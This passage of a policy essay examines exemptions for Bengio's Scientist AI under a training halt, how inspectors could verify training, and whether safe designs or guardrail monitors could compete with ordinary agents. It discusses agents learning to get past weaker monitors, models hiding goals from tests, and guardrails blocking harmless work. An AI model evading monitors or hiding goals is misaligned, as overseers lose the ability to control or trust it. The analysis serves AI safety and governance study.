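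Someone would also have to run the exempt project. Bengio would like a coalition of governments, perhaps working with companies, to fund the most advanced systems and control them jointly, so that no single government or company could use them to dominate the rest. This would suit an exemption better than licensing one laboratory, because the governments would watch one another. The alternative is to exempt any company that builds Predictors. Companies would then have a strong commercial reason to develop Scientist AI, because they could build nothing else of that size, but they would have an equally strong reason to build an agent and call it a Predictor.

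### How inspectors could tell a predictor from an agent

Inspectors could learn very little from the hardware alone. LawZero would train its Predictor with the standard algorithm, on the same type of network and chips that companies use for agents. Bengio describes the process as close to pre-training. A monitor on the chips might be able to detect reinforcement learning, because the model produces many attempts during training. But Scientist AI's Explainer also has to produce many candidate explanations, so the monitor could flag an honest project too.

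Testing the finished system wouldn't be enough either, because the tests might miss a hidden goal. Inspectors would have to check that the training was consequence-invariant, as Bengio and colleagues require, so they would need access from before the run starts.

They could make the developers deposit the dataset in advance and check a random sample for ordinary text that should have been converted into claims and facts. They could also read the training code, which is short compared with the network it produces. They would want a record of every saved version and why one was chosen, because picking the version with the best effects on users would let consequences shape the model again, even if the code stayed the same.

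The developers might still run different code from what they showed. To catch this, inspectors could repeat parts of the training. Suppose the developers save the network 10,000 times during a run and secretly use 1% of the intervals for reinforcement learning. If inspectors rerun 300 intervals chosen at random and compare the results, they have about a 95% chance of catching at least one of the secret ones. For a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, this check would take 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, thirty times the strictest limit, so the inspectors would need an exemption too. The secret 1% would amount to 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice what it took to train DeepSeek-R1, so the compute saved by checking a smaller share of the run would not justify the greater risk of missing it.

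The method assumes that a rerun gives nearly the same result and the developers aren't doing another run elsewhere. Treaty inspectors would have to rule out hidden runs in any case. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that governments should pay for more research on this kind of verification. He said too few researchers are working on it. But he added that many people who have begun to think about the problem consider it quite feasible to make checks reliable by changing software or even hardware.

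Even a perfect inspection of the training run would only show what the network was when training ended. LawZero hopes that a fairly small amount of further training can make an ordinary language model more like Scientist AI. There is no obvious reason why further training shouldn't also work in the other direction, and a Predictor that already knows how agents behave might need little of it to become an agent. Someone could also run the unchanged network in a loop, as in the charity's fundraising software.

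Inspections would continue for as long as the Predictor existed. The safest arrangement is probably to keep the trained network in a guarded facility and let outsiders send it questions. The operators could then see who was asking thousands of questions about how to reach one goal. A laboratory comparing possible experiments would look much the same in the logs, though, so somebody would have to judge what each large user was doing. This monitoring seems workable for a few supervised copies but would be hopeless for a network that anyone could download, so a treaty that exempted Scientist AI would have to forbid its developers from publishing the trained network.

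### Relying on the models that a halt would freeze

Ammann's plan needs AI cooperative enough to be useful, which is why she raises the open question of whether frontier models will stay steerable through 2030. This dependence is awkward because the case for a halt starts from doubts about current training methods, yet the programme would use AI trained by those methods to build the replacement.

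How much of a problem this is depends on the AI's job. An AI can still be useful for writing proofs even if it misbehaves a good deal, but people have to check its work when it drafts world models and specifications. If models became harder to steer each year, that checking would increase until the AI saved no time.

During a halt, researchers would need to establish only that existing models are steerable enough, without having to predict whether future ones will stay steerable. They would also have years to learn how those models behave. A team that had reviewed thousands of draft world models from the same AI assistant would know what it tends to leave out. At present, a new model replaces the assistant before anyone has collected such a record. However, a fault nobody noticed would also remain in every copy. Using models from several companies to check each other would help to the extent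 that their faults differ.

Existing AI models are not a safe foundation in general, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. But having them draft models of a power grid in a closed facility, with a proof checker and human reviewers, is one of their less dangerous uses.

A halt would deprive guaranteed-safe AI research of help from the next generation of AI models. That loss would have been severe in 2024, but it is smaller now that AI can write proofs millions of lines long. Newer models might also draft better world models and specifications, but people would still have to examine them, and a halt would give them time to do so. Scientist AI is in nearly the opposite position because it most needs large training runs, which a halt would prevent unless the treaty made an exception.

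Advocates of guaranteed-safe AI therefore have some reason to prefer a later halt, since each year of progress improves the tools they would have once model development stops. ARIA benefited from such a delay in 2025. But another year of progress might also produce the first models that researchers can't steer well enough to use, and Ammann acknowledges by leaving the question open that nobody knows which year that will be.

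## Whether the finished designs could compete with ordinary AI agents

Premise 5 is that people can deploy the finished design and that unsafe rivals will not displace it. Buyers would compare it with ordinary agents on how well it does a task, how much it costs to build and run, how quickly it finishes, and how many kinds of task it can do. A design can do badly on one of these and still sell. For example, a verified grid controller does only one job, but a grid operator doesn't need it to do anything else. Safety affects the choice mainly when the buyer has to pay for accidents or the law requires safety.

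### The argument that tools lose to agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that AI systems that only inform people (tools) will lose to systems that act (agents), because agents will be more useful and more intelligent.

Agents are more useful than tools that only give advice, because people mostly want results. A tool also needs a person to act on its recommendations, and that person becomes the slowest step. Suppose an AI takes an hour to plan a delivery schedule, and a manager takes another hour to check it and place the orders. An agent that needed no manager would finish in half the time. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the tool and the manager together take 66 minutes and the agent takes six, so the agent is 11 times as fast. As AI improves, keeping a person in the loop becomes a greater disadvantage. Gwern gives the example of advanced chess,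 in which people play with the help of chess programs. By about 2007, players were increasingly losing through human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Few people dispute that there is demand for agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says that companies build agents because doing so makes business sense and users want them. Bengio made a similar point at Davos in 2025, according to Fortune (2026): "That's where they can make the fast buck." A tool's own advice could add to the demand. *Tools want to become agents* points out that a tool is one of its user's resources, so if the user asks it for the best plan for using those resources, the answer may be to let the tool act.

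The claim about intelligence is less obvious. Gwern argues that a system will get better even at answering questions if it can choose what to compute, which data to learn from and which actions to try. If a machine part fails above some temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, an AI that chooses its own tests can start at 500 and halve the range each time, finding the limit to within a degree in ten tests. Testing at random temperatures would typically take more than a thousand. Acting can help even more than choosing data. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human players' moves, which made it about as good as a professional, and then became superhuman by playing against itself.

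He also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always decline to act and work as a tool instead. He notes that this assumes the agent has had enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof also leaves out accidents. An agent's actions can cause harm, so even if it is more capable than a tool, it may be worth less to a buyer who pays for the damage.

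Much of this evidence doesn't count against Scientist AI, because many of the "actions" on Gwern's list happen inside the computer. They include attention (concentrating on the most relevant parts of the input), spending more computation on hard questions, and picking the most informative examples from an existing dataset. Bengio and colleagues forbid training the Predictor on the effects of its answers, but that rule still allows all of these.

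Scientist AI is not trained with rewards for real-world results, so it misses the trial and error that makes agents good at practical tasks. This probably puts it at a disadvantage. Wiblin pointed out in the 80,000 Hours interview that a year or two earlier, models knew a great deal but struggled to navigate a web page until developers gave them a lot of extra training. Scientist AI might close most of the gap by learning from records of other agents' attempts, but ordinary agents would have to produce many of those records, so it could stay somewhat behind them on new kinds of task.

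Gwern concedes that agents are harder to build and can need much more computation to train, but he expects buyers to prefer them anyway unless they are "considerably worse". Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which is on Gwern's reading list, argues instead that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency.

His argument applies less to guaranteed-safe AI, because a verified controller acts by itself. Its weakness is that it works only in fields where people can write a good world model. In those fields, it might be faster than an ordinary agent that people have to supervise. Ammann, in a revised plan for Dalrymple's programme, envisages AI that people could trust in areas that now require human oversight at every step. For example, the manager wouldn't have to check the delivery schedule if a proof covered it.

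### What Scientist AI would cost and how capable it might be

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he doesn't expect the cost of Scientist AI to be "really significantly different" from that of current models, because it would use the same networks and training algorithm. This seems plausible for one full-sized training run, but LawZero would also have to convert the data and pay for the kind of experiments that companies finished years ago for their own method.

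The cost of running the system is harder to predict. Before it releases an answer, the scaffold needs at least three estimates from the Predictor, one for the answer and two of harm, which the guardrail compares. If the Explainer proposed ten sets of hidden causes for each estimate, one answer would take at least 30 evaluations. Ordinary models also write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so Scientist AI might still cost about the same to run, but nobody will know until someone builds it at scale.

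Bengio expects Scientist AI to be more capable than an ordinary model with the same data and computing power. One reason is that the Predictor would have to give a probability for each step of an argument, while an ordinary model can write reasoning that sounds convincing but doesn't support its answer. The other is that a model that has learned causes should cope better when circumstances change. For example, a model that has learned only that traffic jams are common on days when people carry umbrellas will wrongly predict a jam if a shop gives away umbrellas on a dry day. A model that has learned that rain causes both the jams and the umbrellas won't make this mistake.

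Wiblin was "a little bit sceptical", because companies would presumably be investing more in the approach if it were better. Bengio replied that companies didn't really understand it, since he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that they were preoccupied with short-term competition. The first reason is weaker now that the paper has been out since July. But a lack of investment is only indirect evidence against the approach, because a company might find it promising and still prefer that someone else pay for the first trial. Wiblin suggested that a company that was already behind might take the risk, but neither he nor Bengio named one.

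Little direct evidence supports either view, because nobody has trained a full Predictor. The safety theorem doesn't show whether one would be competitive, since a system can be safe and useless. Bengio and colleagues note that a system that answered every question with the same probability would also be consequence-invariant.

Some buyers might choose a more honest system even if it were no more capable. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that frontier models are often too confident in their answers, and that he would rather have a system that admits when it doesn't know.

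Suppose two models each answer 600 out of 1,000 questions correctly and get any others they attempt wrong. If one attempts 60% of the remaining 400, then 240 of the 840 answers it gives users are wrong, or about 29%. If the other attempts only 10%, then 40 of its 640 answers are wrong, or about 6%.

A model that guesses less would be worth more to a customer who has to check the answers or pay for mistakes. But Scientist AI would lose this advantage if companies could reduce guessing by ordinary training. Even then, a model that admits it doesn't know a fact might still mislead people when it has a goal, which is the main problem Scientist AI is meant to solve.

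### If only approved designs are legal

If governments keep banning other powerful AI after one of the designs is ready, the design only has to be better than the legal alternatives, not better than frontier agents. Those alternatives might be older models, narrow systems and human experts. Hospitals, banks and ministries that wanted more capable AI would have to buy the approved design, even if it was slow or expensive. The designs would compete most easily under such a ban, but it may be the hardest situation to bring about politically. ARIA no longer counts on a timely consensus that powerful AI should run only behind gatekeepers.

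A defector would gain a lot, because its competitors would be obeying the rules. Gwern observes that if human supervisors account for half the delay in a trading firm's decisions, the firm can at most double its speed while it keeps them. A firm that secretly used an agent would escape that limit. But it couldn't sell access to the agent, which is how AI companies make much of their money.

Suppose a firm that secretly ran an AI agent would earn $1 billion if undetected and lose $5 billion in penalties if caught. Breaking the halt would be profitable on average only if the chance of being caught was below one in six. Penalties like that could deter most companies. A government that wanted an agent for cyberattacks or weapons research wouldn't need customers and might not fear a fine, so governments seem more likely to break the halt.

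### If the designs meet agents in an open market

If the treaty ended the ban for everyone as soon as one safe design existed, that design would start with a lead. It would already have customers, while companies that wanted to build new agents would first have to restart large training runs. The lead might not last long, because those companies could start with models from before the halt and use any research published since, including work on Scientist AI.

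The designs would probably sell best where mistakes have serious consequences. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin suggested banking and the military, and Bengio agreed that early versions of Scientist AI would probably go to such customers. Ammann's list of uses for formally verified systems includes energy networks, transport signalling, industrial control and medical devices. Operators in these fields often have to convince a regulator that their equipment is safe, and a proof could help.

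Suppose an ordinary agent would run a power grid for £10 million a year less than a verified controller, but would add a 1% annual chance of a blackout that costs £2 billion. The added risk costs £20 million a year on average, so the verified controller is cheaper overall. If the blackout cost only £500 million, the added risk would cost an average of £5 million a year, and the agent would be cheaper. An operator that didn't have to compensate its customers for blackouts would prefer the agent in both cases.

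The people who make the decisions also have to accept the proof. Ammann writes that a proof is worth only as much as "the set of parties willing to act on it". If a regulator required the same human supervisors with or without a proof, the operator would pay for the proof without gaining any speed.

ARIA aims for applications worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year, which is small next to the hundreds of billions of dollars that Wiblin says companies are spending to build general-purpose AI. In most other work, such as writing software or planning a holiday, a mistake usually does the user little harm, and ordinary agents would be faster and handle a wider range of tasks. The agentic version of Scientist AI could change this if it worked as Bengio hopes.

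In an open market, a customer can pass over the safe design and buy an ordinary agent without breaking any rule. That customer gets faster service, which gives its competitors a reason to do the same. Bengio argues that most companies would choose safety if they could have it without losing capability, and he agreed when Wiblin added "Depending on the cost".

Bengio also expects that governments would find it much easier to require safety once someone had demonstrated a safe and competent AI, because they would no longer fear that regulation would leave their own companies behind. This is a good argument, and such requirements are probably the most realistic way for the designs to spread beyond the high-risk fields. But the requirements would work by keeping AI that doesn't meet them off the market, and the argument gets weaker the more capability the safe design gives up.

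### If the designs guard existing agents

LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail for other companies' models. According to The Logic, it hopes to work with developers such as Cohere, a Canadian AI company. The guardrail would compete with other monitors but mostly avoid competing with agents, because the developer keeps its agent and adds the guardrail as a check.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that companies now have two kinds of monitor. One is a small network that a smarter agent could learn to get past. The other is a full-sized model that people have no more reason to trust than the agent, which he compares to a prison guard the prisoners can corrupt. Wiblin mentioned that Anthropic was using its model Mythos to monitor itself. A Predictor that learned differently would probably make different mistakes, so it could be worth having even if it was less capable than the agent.

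Wiblin estimated that a monitor as capable as the agent would roughly double the computing power required. Bengio accepted this but said that a guardrail might need less because it specialises in predicting harm. That is in some tension with his warning that an agent can defeat a less capable monitor. A specialised guardrail might predict harm well enough to avoid this problem, but this needs testing against strong agents.

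For many customers, the wrongly blocked actions would matter more than the computing cost. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of them harmful, and the guardrail catches 90% of the harmful actions but wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It would stop nine harmful actions and about 10,000 harmless ones. Only about one in 1,100 blocked actions would be harmful, because harmful actions are so rare.

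If an employee spends three minutes reviewing each blocked action, the reviews take about 500 hours a day, which is full-time work for 63 people. At $40 an hour, the company pays about $20,000 a day, or $2,200 for each harmful action it stops. That is cheap if a harmful action typically costs the company $1 million. If a harmful action typically costs $1,000, the company spends $20,000 a day to save $9,000, and it saves nothing if the harm falls on outsiders who can't sue.

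A company could skip the reviews and let blocked actions fail, but its agents would become unreliable. If each harmless action has a 1% chance of being wrongly blocked, independently of the others, a task that takes 100 such actions has a 63% chance of at least one wrong block.

| Harmful actions caught | Harmless actions wrongly blocked | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked per day | Review time per day | Chance of a wrong block in a 100-action task |
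|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 1 a day | 10,000 | 500 hours | 63% |
| 99% | 1% | 1 every 10 days | 10,000 | 500 hours | 63% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 1 a day | 1,000 | 50 hours | 10% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 1 a day | 100 | 5 hours | 1% |

Raising the catch rate from 90% to 99% prevents nine-tenths of the remaining harm but doesn't reduce the reviewing. Reducing wrong blocks saves a lot of money without preventing further harm, so a company that mainly cared about cost would work on that, most easily by making the guardrail more permissive, which lets more harmful actions through. A more accurate Predictor could improve both rates at once. But Bengio and colleagues would have the guardrail withhold answers when it is very uncertain and the stakes are high, so it might block a lot of harmless work on unfamiliar tasks.

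Using two monitors in sequence could work better than using one. Suppose a monitor that needs little computing power has the error rates in the first row, and a Predictor then examines only the actions it flags. If the Predictor clears 99% of the harmless ones and still blocks 90% of the harmful ones, the company blocks about 100 harmless actions and eight harmful ones a day. The Predictor runs on only 1% of all actions, so the computing power needed is far less than double. This works only if the agent can't learn to get past the first monitor, and Bengio worries that it could.

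A company that turned its guardrail off would save on reviews and finish more tasks. Customers would notice the better service immediately, but outsiders might take a long time to notice that ten harmful actions a day were getting through instead of one. The company could also keep the guardrail and quietly loosen it. Regulators would therefore need to check whether the company had installed a guardrail, how strictly it was set, and what its error rates were.

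LawZero doesn't seem worried about sales. A team member told The Logic that they would open champagne if other models became so safe that nobody bought a product that was only 10% better. That is a good attitude for a nonprofit, but the product might also fail because it blocks too much, even though other models have not become any safer.

### Other people's unsafe AI

A safe system doesn't stop other people from running unsafe ones. A bank with verified software might resist attacks by someone else's AI agent, but that agent could still attack a hospital or help design a pathogen.

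Suppose 100 developers each run a system with an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe within ten years. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 63%. If 99 of the developers switch to a design with negligible risk, the chance falls to about 1%. Partial adoption can therefore greatly reduce the risk, but nearly all of what remains comes from the developer that didn't switch. That developer would probably be less careful than average. If its system had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 20%, even with negligible risk from the other 99.

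The owner of a safe design can make it unsafe. Part of Scientist AI's guardrail is ordinary code around the network, which is easy to inspect but also easy for anyone who controls the computers to delete. Bengio acknowledges that someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail or tell the AI to "fend for yourself".

A more ordinary owner might leave the guardrail in place and change its definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues include the concentration of economic, computational or political resources in a single actor among their examples of harms that designers could specify. A guardrail with that definition might refuse to help plan a coup, but an owner who wanted to plan one would choose a different definition. Guaranteed-safe AI has the same problem, since an owner could write a specification for a weapon and get a proof that the weapon works.

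Bengio's answer to both problems is his treaty and joint control of the most advanced AI by a coalition of governments. He told 80,000 Hours that if ten governments had to decide together, their decisions would be more likely to hold up even if one was a "bad apple". Wiblin objected that the group might oppress the rest of the world, that one member might seize control, or that the leaders might turn on their own citizens, and he pointed out that companies, unlike governments, have no armies. Bengio would start with democracies that make clear commitments to each other and eventually include the whole world. He doesn't claim this is guaranteed to work.

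Wiblin also pointed out that countries such as Canada, Britain and Australia can hardly compete with the leading AI companies using the same methods, but might succeed by pursuing a different one. Bengio agreed and added that more reliable AI would give such countries bargaining power. How much would depend on how well Scientist AI performed. If it was clearly better than ordinary agents, other countries would want it, but the members would also be tempted to keep it for themselves. If it was worse, the members would be asking other countries to give up a stronger technology, and would probably need inspections and penalties much like those of the original halt.
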